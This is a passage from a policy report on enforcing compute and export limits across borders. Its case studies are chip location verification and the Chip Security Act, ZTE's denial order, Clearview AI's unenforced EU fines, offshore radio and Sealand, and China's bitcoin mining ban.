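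The announcement weakened the chip industry's main technical objection to compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Two and a half weeks later Nvidia was requiring its own customers to use a tracking system.

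### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

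The committee's text requires less than Senator Elizabeth Warren described when she said the bill would mean that any chip leaving the United States was "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department decides which kinds are acceptable. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, that their existing security practices can be accepted, and that the department can waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

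Periodic audits of the buyer's site would also count. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner with enough notice can prepare for the auditors. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection. If the Commerce Department accepted scheduled audits, the law would add little to the checks that had already failed in that case.

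The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December it received the last approval it needed from a committee chairman to be attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that people familiar with the negotiations said the text had changed only slightly. Both chambers still had to pass the final package, and the president had to sign it. If he signs it in December, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027.

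The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. These provisions would help with the cases that location checks miss. Foster wants a stricter law. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. His plan would bring American law much closer to Petrie's design.

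### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia opposes any feature that would let someone disable an exported chip remotely without the user's consent. In August 2025, it said its chips had no such "kill switch" and that the government should not require one (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company has since said its chips contain no physical trackers either.

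A good security argument supports Nvidia's position. Anyone who stole the ability to turn off smuggled chips could also turn off a hospital's, and could do enormous damage. A licensing scheme has a similar weakness, because chips would halt everywhere if the authoriser stopped working for long enough. Petrie suggests making each licence last perhaps several days, to leave time to restore contact, and keeping backups of the signing keys in different places. Neither measure would protect a buyer against an authoriser that chose to stop issuing licences.

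The commercial objection is that foreign buyers may suspect a chip that reports to an American company also contains a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get into the system. China has the most reason to worry, since the United States already restricts which chips China can buy and might want to disable the ones it has. An assurance that the chip only reports its location may not persuade a government that cannot inspect every circuit. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the same question about trust in American technology more generally.

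These objections apply much more strongly to remote shutdown than to location reporting. Customers can read the source code of Fleet Intelligence, and a timed reply does not give anyone control of the chip. People also accept some built-in controls when they benefit from them. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, gives the example of the security module in iPhones, which allows only legitimate software to start and so makes stolen phones less useful. A data-centre owner might welcome a lock that made its chips worthless to thieves if it trusted whoever issued the licences.

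Licensing would be most useful for chips sold to China, but buyers there would be the hardest to persuade to accept it. In principle, it could allow the United States to sell Chinese customers chips that it now withholds, because it could disable the chips later if the buyer broke the conditions. But a Chinese developer would be building its business on machines that Washington could turn off by not renewing their licenses. Many would probably prefer a slower Huawei chip, especially if their government encouraged them to.

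### Chips the checks would miss

A new location-reporting requirement does little about chips already smuggled into China. Nvidia could offer a firmware update to add this feature to H100s, and honest owners in Malaysia might install it, but a buyer of smuggled servers has no reason to. The Chip Security Act would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it might never cover chips that don't legally change hands again.

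Some owners keep their chips offline for good reasons, such as protecting military or medical data. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, suggests auditing these chips on site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

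This check needs few chips. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its stock, a request for 30 randomly chosen chips has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one missing chip. The owner of a large data centre could spare 30 chips for a few days, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

The United States cannot require Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to add landmark checks or renewable licences, and China would have little reason to require them itself unless it joined an agreement that covered its own developers too. As China makes more good chips, American location checks can cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

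Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that anyone with physical control of a machine can cut its power or openly refuse to run the test. The regulator would notice, and Nvidia could stop supplying new chips and support, but the old chips would keep working. Only a licensing lock could stop them remotely, and a government that had seized thousands of chips could assign its best engineers to defeat the lock.

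## Punishing companies across a border: ZTE and Clearview AI

A regulator that cannot enter a foreign company's buildings can still hurt the company by withholding something it needs. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE needed American parts, and in 2018 American officials stopped most of its business by cutting them off. Clearview AI, an American developer of face-recognition software, needs almost nothing from Europe and has ignored European fines for years.

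### ZTE's two settlements

ZTE broke American export rules by building telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment and by shipping equipment to North Korea. Its legal department wrote a memorandum in 2011 on how to evade those rules, and its chief executive approved it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* describes how ZTE, while under American investigation, formed a "Contract Data Induction Team" in early 2016 to destroy or hide records of its recent Iranian business. Each member had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000. ZTE also lied to its outside lawyers, who unknowingly repeated the lies to the US government.

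In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million and a ban on ZTE's access to American exports for seven years, and could impose both if ZTE broke the terms.

ZTE had told the government that it was disciplining 39 employees and officials for their part in the scheme. In February 2018 BIS asked for proof. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and that all but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken foolish risks throughout the investigation, and imposed the ban on 15 April 2018.

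ZTE's case casts doubt on the idea that a large enough penalty guarantees obedience. The company had a great deal to lose, but the managers responsible for cutting their colleagues' pay had their own reasons not to, and they may not have expected anyone to ask for the records. This fits the finding that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the size of the penalty. BIS did not think a larger fine would help either, reasoning that if $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million probably wouldn't.

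American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to the legal news site JD Supra. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased. It still had enough cash but could not buy the parts it needed.

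In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow at an American bank. It replaced its whole board and senior leadership. It also accepted, for ten years, a team of compliance monitors chosen by BIS and answerable to it. BIS lifted the ban in July, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), but imposed a new suspended ban for the same ten years.

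These terms gave the United States much more power over ZTE than the 2017 settlement had. In the deterrence model used earlier, the monitors raise the chance of detection, and the escrow account raises reach, because American officials can take that money without help from a Chinese court.

### Denial orders, the Entity List and foreign factories

The ban on ZTE was a denial order, which BIS can issue against a company or person that has broken its rules. Such an order bars the target from taking part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology under American export control. Nobody else may export such items to the target, finance its purchases of them or repair the ones it already has. Even servicing the target's foreign-made machines is unlawful if the work uses a controlled American part.

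BIS can add a company that has broken no law to the Entity List if it considers the company a risk to American national security or foreign policy. It can still license harmless sales to a listed company, so the list is more flexible than a denial order. ZTE went on the list in March 2016, but temporary licences kept it supplied while it negotiated, so the listing did much less damage than the denial order two years later.

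Neither measure would achieve much if the target could buy equivalent goods from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS deals with this through the foreign direct product rule, under which an item made abroad can fall under American export controls if its maker used specified American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The item need not contain any American parts. Almost every advanced chip qualifies, because chip designers use software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and chip factories use machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The rule is a large part of why BIS can claim authority over a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

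Foreign suppliers obey US bans because a chipmaker that openly supplied a banned customer would risk fines, prosecution of any executive who visited the United States, and a ban of its own. TSMC gets most of its revenue from American customers and could not keep its most advanced factories running for long without spare parts and maintenance from American companies, so hardly any single Chinese buyer is worth the risk of a ban.

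The American government therefore puts pressure on the target through suppliers that need the United States more than they need the target. This is outcasting, the enforcement by exclusion described earlier. It is weaker against suppliers that the United States has already cut off, because they have much less to lose. One example is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

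### Why the ban ended after three months

ZTE employed about 75,000 people, and the Chinese government had something to offer the United States in return for saving their jobs. On 13 May 2018, four days after ZTE announced that it had stopped operating, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to give it "a way to get back into business, fast". *Senate Banking Committee Votes 23-2 to Rebuke Trump on ZTE Reprieve*, from Senator Reed's office, quotes the message, which also said that China had lost too many jobs.

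The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) called the order a regulatory action unrelated to trade. But China raised ZTE in trade talks in May and June, and Trump described his change of mind as a personal favour to Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018).

Many in Congress wanted the ban back. In June the Senate passed a bill that would have restored it, and ZTE's shares fell 27 per cent, as Fortune's *Why ZTE Shares Are Plunging Again* (2018) reported. But the House had proposed only to stop the American government from buying ZTE's products. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the Senate's version in July, and Senator Marco Rubio complained that they had done so in exchange for a separate deal on foreign investment.

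ZTE's two settlements were large, about $2.3 billion including the money in escrow, but other companies could see that the United States might shorten a penalty if the target's government had something to trade. The ban on ZTE may also have been too severe to last. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions includes milder steps for this reason, and BIS could have imposed the suspended $300 million fine. BIS skipped that step, and the president then refused to let a huge company be destroyed over reprimands it hadn't issued and bonuses it shouldn't have paid.

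### Huawei had time to prepare

Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company, went on the Entity List in May 2019. At first, foreign factories could keep making the chips it designed, because those chips contained little controlled American content. BIS closed that gap in May and August 2020 with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei, and TSMC, Huawei's main chipmaker, stopped supplying it that September. Huawei had seen what happened to ZTE, and it used the roughly sixteen months between the listing and the cutoff to build up stocks.

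The cut-off still badly damaged Huawei. It sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and its revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. But Huawei had its own chip designers, a large home market and a government that wanted it to survive. In August 2023 it released a phone with a main processor that SMIC had made in China, using a more advanced process than the American controls were meant to allow. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 level.

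Huawei also makes China's best-known AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its leading model in 2025, puts two processors in one package and has roughly four-fifths of an H100's theoretical speed. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that year that its chips were still a generation behind American ones and that it made up for this by linking many of them together. In September 2025 the company announced that it would release its next chip, the Ascend 950, in 2026 and further models in 2027 and 2028. It planned to link up to 8,192 of the new chips in one system. Such a system can train large models, but it uses more electricity and is harder to program than one with fewer, faster chips.

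Quantity has been a bigger problem. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slow and spoils more chips. The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At four-fifths of an H100 each, that is 160,000 H100-equivalents, when Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful chips a year. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. Some of the supply also came from abroad. In 2024 TSMC stopped deliveries to a Chinese customer after a processor of the kind it had made for that customer was found in Huawei's AI hardware.

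Critics of export controls cite this history to argue that each cut-off makes the next less effective. A company that has seen a rival lose its suppliers will look for replacements before it loses its own, and its government will help pay for them. In May 2018, while ZTE was still shut down, Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

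The argument is right that American leverage declines, but it can overstate how fast. China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the ban on ZTE, so the leverage would have declined anyway. A cut-off also keeps much of its power until the target has replaced the last part it can't do without. Suppose a company buys 30 per cent of its components from the United States and replaces a fifth of the remaining American ones each year. After five years only about 10 per cent of its components are American, but a ban still stops production if the company can't make a phone without them. For Chinese AI chips, the hardest things to replace are lithography machines and advanced memory, and Huawei was still working around the lack of both six years after it lost access to TSMC.

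How much warning a company gets before a cut-off matters at least as much as how often cut-offs are repeated. ZTE had very little time to prepare, Huawei had more than a year, and the current rules give every Chinese AI developer an indefinite period. A regulator that wants to keep a cut-off effective should therefore threaten it rarely and carry it out quickly, although this conflicts with the advice to begin with persuasion and escalate slowly.

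### Fines that Clearview ignored

Clearview collects photographs of faces from public websites and computes a numerical code from each face. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The company claims to have more than 60 billion images. Its customers are mostly American police forces and government agencies.

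The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. A company with a European office normally deals with one lead regulator. heise online's *Clearview* explains that Clearview has no such office, so every national regulator can fine it, but only on behalf of that country's residents. Four EU regulators have fined Clearview, and the British regulator acted under the UK's own version of the law.

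| Regulator | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its order | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

France penalized Clearview a second time after the company sent no proof for two months that it had stopped collecting French residents' data or deleted what it had, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. The Dutch regulator also ordered Clearview to end its violations and said it would have to pay up to €5.1 million more if it disobeyed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

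The EU fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it, based on a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb reported in TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) quotes Clearview's position that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it.

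To collect a fine from Clearview, a European regulator would need help from an American court. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes over money, but they have traditionally refused to collect another government's fines, and the model law that many states have adopted on foreign judgments excludes such fines. European regulators therefore have almost no power to collect. The Dutch fine was one and a half times the French one, but the increase made almost no difference to what Clearview could expect to pay.

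A regulator with unpaid fines may still be able to collect them. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, and companies had paid barely €20 million of that by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm an Irish fine before the company owes it, and the companies appeal. But Google, Meta and TikTok have European headquarters in Dublin and earn billions in the EU, so an Irish court can make them pay if they lose. Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions against it, yet the regulators still cannot collect its fines.

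American plaintiffs did much better. In 2022 Clearview settled a case in an Illinois state court by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2024 it settled a group of privacy lawsuits in federal court there, in a deal that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. Clearview did not have the cash, so it offered the people in its database a share of the company's future value.

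European regulators can at least control European buyers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the company says it now has no customers in the EU. A ban on selling there would therefore cost it no revenue, and American customers could still search its database for Europeans' faces. Photographs of residents are the only thing Clearview uses from Europe, and anyone with an internet connection can copy them.

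### The British appeal

Clearview contested only the British fine. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British regulator, had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It upheld three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that British law could reach the company even though it served foreign police forces and governments.

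Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which began hearing it on 19 October 2026. The company argues that British law covers only businesses that monitor people's behaviour themselves, and that it only supplies a search tool. The regulator replies that collecting and organising the images is already monitoring, and points to Clearview's marketing, which offered intelligence about "behavioral trends". Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International also argues that only governments, not private contractors, can claim government immunity.

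The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the fine was justified. The Commissioner could win at every stage and still be unable to collect the fine in New York.

Clearview's lawyers also told the court that the British order to delete UK residents' data would force the company out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That is hard to believe, because Clearview has defied a similar French order for years and stayed in business, though the claim may be true of an enforceable order.

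### Going after the managers

A company can avoid Europe permanently more easily than its executives can. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. NL Times reports that he argued directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and choose not to. The regulator does not appear to have fined any of them since.

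In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Some privacy violations are crimes in Austria, so prosecutors could use tools that a privacy regulator lacks, including EU-wide procedures. The executives could in theory go to prison. There is no public sign that prosecutors have charged anyone, and noyb suggests the executives would mainly be at risk when they travel to Europe.

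Canadian police showed how effective that risk can be when they arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport in December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver before reaching an agreement with the prosecutors. China responded to her arrest within days by detaining two Canadians, and released them only when she went home. An Austrian prosecutor who wanted Clearview's managers arrested this way would need them to travel through a country willing to do it, and would need the American government not to object.

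### Which AI developers need the European market

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. As of early December, it did not appear to have fined a developer or barred a model from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a developer with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for a smaller one. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €300 million, but would lose €2 billion in sales every year if it were excluded from the European market. Exclusion is therefore the more serious threat to a large developer. But if a developer earns less than 3 per cent of its turnover in the EU, a single maximum fine would exceed a year's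 European sales, and the developer might prefer to leave.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are like ZTE in this respect, because they have European offices, staff and paying customers that they want to keep. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, then added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service about four weeks later. But a developer can also withhold a particular product rather than comply. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable.

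The Chinese developer DeepSeek has behaved more like Clearview. When the Italian regulator questioned it in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Apple and Google have plenty to lose in Europe, as TSMC has in the United States, so the Commission could probably use them to keep an unwilling developer's app from most European customers. It could do much less about models that DeepSeek has released for anyone to download. European websites could remove their copies, but no one can recall the copies that people already have.

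The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there, unless the model is less powerful and released under an open licence. The representative gives the Commission somebody to contact, but not necessarily any assets to seize. Clearview had a similar duty under the GDPR, and the Dutch regulator found that it had never appointed anyone.

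Exclusion also penalizes sales rather than training. A developer that trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research has not put the model on the European market, so the Commission has nothing to withdraw. The European power would therefore enforce a compute cap best against developers that depend on steady European sales.

The Commission also has to consider how the American government would respond. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. European companies and research centres train models on Nvidia's chips, and Washington could cut off their supply if the Commission shut a leading American developer out of the European market.

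## Bans that drove activity elsewhere: offshore radio and bitcoin mining

When a government bans an activity, the people who profit from it may move it elsewhere. In the 1960s, unlicensed radio stations broadcast to Britain and the Netherlands from ships and platforms in the North Sea. In 2021, China banned bitcoin mining, and within months many miners moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries.

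### Radio from beyond the three-mile limit

In the early 1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio in Britain and played much less pop music than many listeners wanted. British broadcasting law applied only within territorial waters, which extended three miles from shore. Radio Caroline began broadcasting from a ship beyond that limit in March 1964, and rivals followed on other ships and on sea forts that the military had abandoned after the Second World War. Advertising funded the stations. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) cites an estimate that Radio London earned more than £1 million from advertising in 1966.

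For a more permanent station, the Dutch company REM built a platform in Cork harbour, Ireland, towed it to a site about 10 km off the Dutch coast and fixed it to the seabed. REM began broadcasting radio and television from it in August 1964. The Dutch parliament responded with a law covering structures fixed to the seabed outside territorial waters. On 17 December, armed officers boarded the platform and shut down the transmitters.

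The raid ended one station, but offshore broadcasting continued. Radio Veronica had broadcast from a ship off the same coast since 1960, and the new law did not cover ships. The station carried on until 1974, when the Netherlands made it illegal to work for such stations or supply them. REM's backers founded a legal broadcaster, TROS, which became one of the country's largest.

### Britain's ban on supplies and advertising

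British ministers mostly tolerated the stations until June 1966, when one radio entrepreneur shot another dead in a dispute over a fort. A jury acquitted the shooter of manslaughter, but the government began prosecuting stations on forts inside the three-mile limit. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran Radio Essex from a fort in the Thames Estuary, was fined £100 that November. He closed the station at Christmas and moved his equipment to Roughs Tower, another fort about seven miles from the coast.

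From August 1967, the Marine Broadcasting Offences Act banned British citizens from taking part in broadcasts from the high seas, anyone in Britain from helping with them, and businesses from advertising on them. Britain had little power over a ship in international waters, but it could enforce the Act without sending anyone to sea, for example against a London company that bought airtime. Almost all the stations, including Radio London, had closed by the day the Act took effect.

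Radio Caroline kept broadcasting with supplies from the Netherlands, where it was still legal to provide them. But it struggled to pay its bills, and in March 1968 the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them to Amsterdam over the debt. The station returned in 1972 and broadcast from the sea, with long breaks, until 1990.

According to Grimmelmann, ministers had already worried that foreigners could run a station entirely from abroad, because European countries were slow to ratify a treaty against offshore broadcasting. The Dutch eventually used force against Caroline too. In August 1989, armed officers boarded its ship in international waters, with British officials present, and removed much of the equipment. The station resumed broadcasting at low power about six weeks later.

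It is hard to say how much of the Act's success came from its penalties, because the government also gave listeners a substitute. In September 1967 the BBC launched Radio 1, a pop station, and hired presenters from the ships, including John Peel of Radio London. A regulator enforcing a compute cap would have no obvious substitute to offer a developer that wants the forbidden system itself.

### An armed fort that Britain left alone

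Bates had taken Roughs Tower from Radio Caroline's staff, and in 1967 his men used petrol bombs to repel Caroline's attempts to retake it. The British government wanted to destroy the fort because it feared someone would broadcast from it, but the Ministry of Defence would do so only after someone else had removed its occupants. Officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. The press then discovered that Royal Marines were standing by to occupy the fort, and the plan stalled.

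In September 1967 Bates declared the fort an independent state, the Principality of Sealand. In May 1968 his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a vessel working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged both men with firearms offences the next time they came ashore. In October 1968 the court held that it lacked jurisdiction, because Parliament had meant the Firearms Act to apply only within the country's ordinary territorial limits. The court did not hold that Sealand was a state. Parliament could have made the shooting a crime under British law, but had not.

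The government could now have changed the law or sent the marines. Officials met that November and found no reasons "that would justify the use of force or the passage of special legislation". As far as they knew, Bates was doing no actual harm. For two years, vessels maintaining nearby buoys and lights carried armed guards, but Britain otherwise left him alone. In October 1987 it extended its territorial waters to 12 miles, which then included the fort, but it still did not evict the family.

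Bates's armed holdout on Roughs Tower did little to weaken Britain's broadcasting ban. He appears never to have run a commercial station from the tower, and the Act had made it very hard to find advertisers for one. He also still depended on the mainland. In 1978 investigators traced the shore end of his private radio link to his flat in Southend, raided the flat and confiscated the equipment. He pleaded guilty to unlicensed broadcasting and paid a £250 fine.

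Sealand's claim to be a state did not protect Allan Weiner, an American radio engineer, either. In 1987 the US Coast Guard and the communications regulator arrested him after he had broadcast for five days from a ship off Long Island. He tried again in 1988 with the ship registered under Sealand's flag, and the US government obtained a court order against him within three days of his first broadcast that year.

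Britain could safely wait because Bates was harmless. It had contingency plans to take the fort by frigate or helicopter, and it would have had much less reason to wait if he had been training a dangerous AI system there.

### HavenCo's commercial failure

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs founded HavenCo, which rented out servers on Sealand to customers who wanted to keep their data away from other countries' courts. They planned to have four guards with heavy machine guns and hoped for revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

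No government shut HavenCo down. It attracted only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that provided its cable connection went bankrupt, leaving HavenCo with a satellite link of 128 kilobits per second, about as fast as a good home connection at the time. Co-founder Ryan Lackey estimated that hosting a server there cost ten times as much as on land.

The customers also gained little for their money. A company that does business in Britain must obey a British court order to hand over its data, wherever the server is. Gambling companies needed to take payments, so they set up in countries with banks and usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

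HavenCo also had problems with its hosts, the Bates family. In 2002 the family rejected a customer's plan to stream films from Sealand because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them. That November they agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his computers, though Michael Bates disputes this. Lackey had no independent court on Sealand to turn to, and Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much.

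An AI developer that moved to a tiny or lawless state would risk much more. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $350 million at the price in Greg Lui's indictment, and the host could seize them or demand a share of the profits. The chips would also need about 14 megawatts of power, far more than anyone could easily supply to a platform 120 feet long and 50 feet wide in the North Sea.

### China bans a kind of computing

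Bitcoin miners race to guess a number that meets the bitcoin network's requirements. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds, adds a batch of transactions to the network's public ledger, and receives new bitcoins as a reward. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second. Most miners use specialised machines that cannot do any other work.

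In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and in June provinces such as Sichuan ordered power companies to cut miners off. In September the central government banned new mining projects and ordered existing ones phased out.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the world hashrate at 57 EH/s at its lowest point, on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before China's ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. Some of this growth came from new machines rather than relocated ones, but the ban reduced world bitcoin mining for only about half a year.

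The centre estimated these shares of world mining:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The ban does not explain all of China's decline. Its share had already fallen from 75 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to *University of Cambridge Visualisation Shows How Bitcoin Mining Fell in China* (2021). The centre's Michel Rauchs also noted this earlier fall in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021). A country's share can also fall because miners elsewhere add machines, even if its own miners keep all of theirs. American mining grew from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s in the first half of 2021, mostly before the Chinese crackdown.

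### Why the zero was probably wrong

Nobody counts mining machines directly. A single miner rarely wins the race, so most join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each member connects, and the address usually indicates a country. Four pools gave the Cambridge researchers totals by country, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the world's miners had the same distribution:

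country's share = hashrate from that country's addresses ÷ total hashrate of the reporting pools

The result depends on which pools take part, because a pool popular with American miners will make the American share look larger. Miners can also distort it by disguising their internet addresses. If a miner in Sichuan connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a computer in another country, the pool records the miner in that country. An internet address is much easier to fake than the signal timing used to locate AI chips.

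Two oddities in the data suggest that many miners hid their location. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have about 5 per cent of world mining, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. China's recorded hashrate also rose from zero in August 2021 to 30.5 EH/s in September, 22 per cent of the world total. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many never stopped, hid behind foreign addresses in July and August, and then grew confident enough to use Chinese relays. Miners have a financial reason to use a nearby relay, because connection delays can make them lose their reward.

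If so, some of the mining attributed to other countries that August was in China, and the ban removed less mining than it first appeared to. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relied on where customers seem to log in from.

### Hosts that changed their minds

Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap electricity. Its recorded mining peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts followed, and in January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during political unrest. It also raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. By 2026 it was courting miners again, offering cheap power in return for a share of their profits, according to CoinGeek's *Poolin bankrupt, Core Scientific pays $42M to end Proto deal*.

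The United States gained the most from the ban. At the end of 2021 Georgia had about 31 per cent of American mining, and Texas and Kentucky about 11 per cent each. Miners found low-cost electricity and available sites in these states, and some legislatures passed laws to attract them. But New York, which had about 10 per cent, began a two-year pause in November 2022 on new permits for mining operations that ran on their own fossil-fuel power plants. In 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned mining company to sell its land next to a nuclear missile base in Wyoming.

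It was hard to predict which countries would become hosts. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its recorded mining fell after August 2021 while its central bank was lobbying for a ban. By 2026 Russia had 16.9 per cent of the world's hashrate, second only to the United States, according to Hashrate Index data in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026).

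The Cambridge researchers also cite a study which suggests that the Chinese ban, by moving mining elsewhere, increased bitcoin's environmental damage. If one country alone banned large AI training runs, it could similarly push them to places with weaker safety rules.

### Mining returns to China

Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the country's ban. In late 2025 the mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14 per cent of world mining, or about 145 exahashes per second (EH/s), according to Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). At the time, there were rumours of police raids in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The 2026 figures in Bitcoinist put China's share at 12 per cent, which would be about 114 EH/s.

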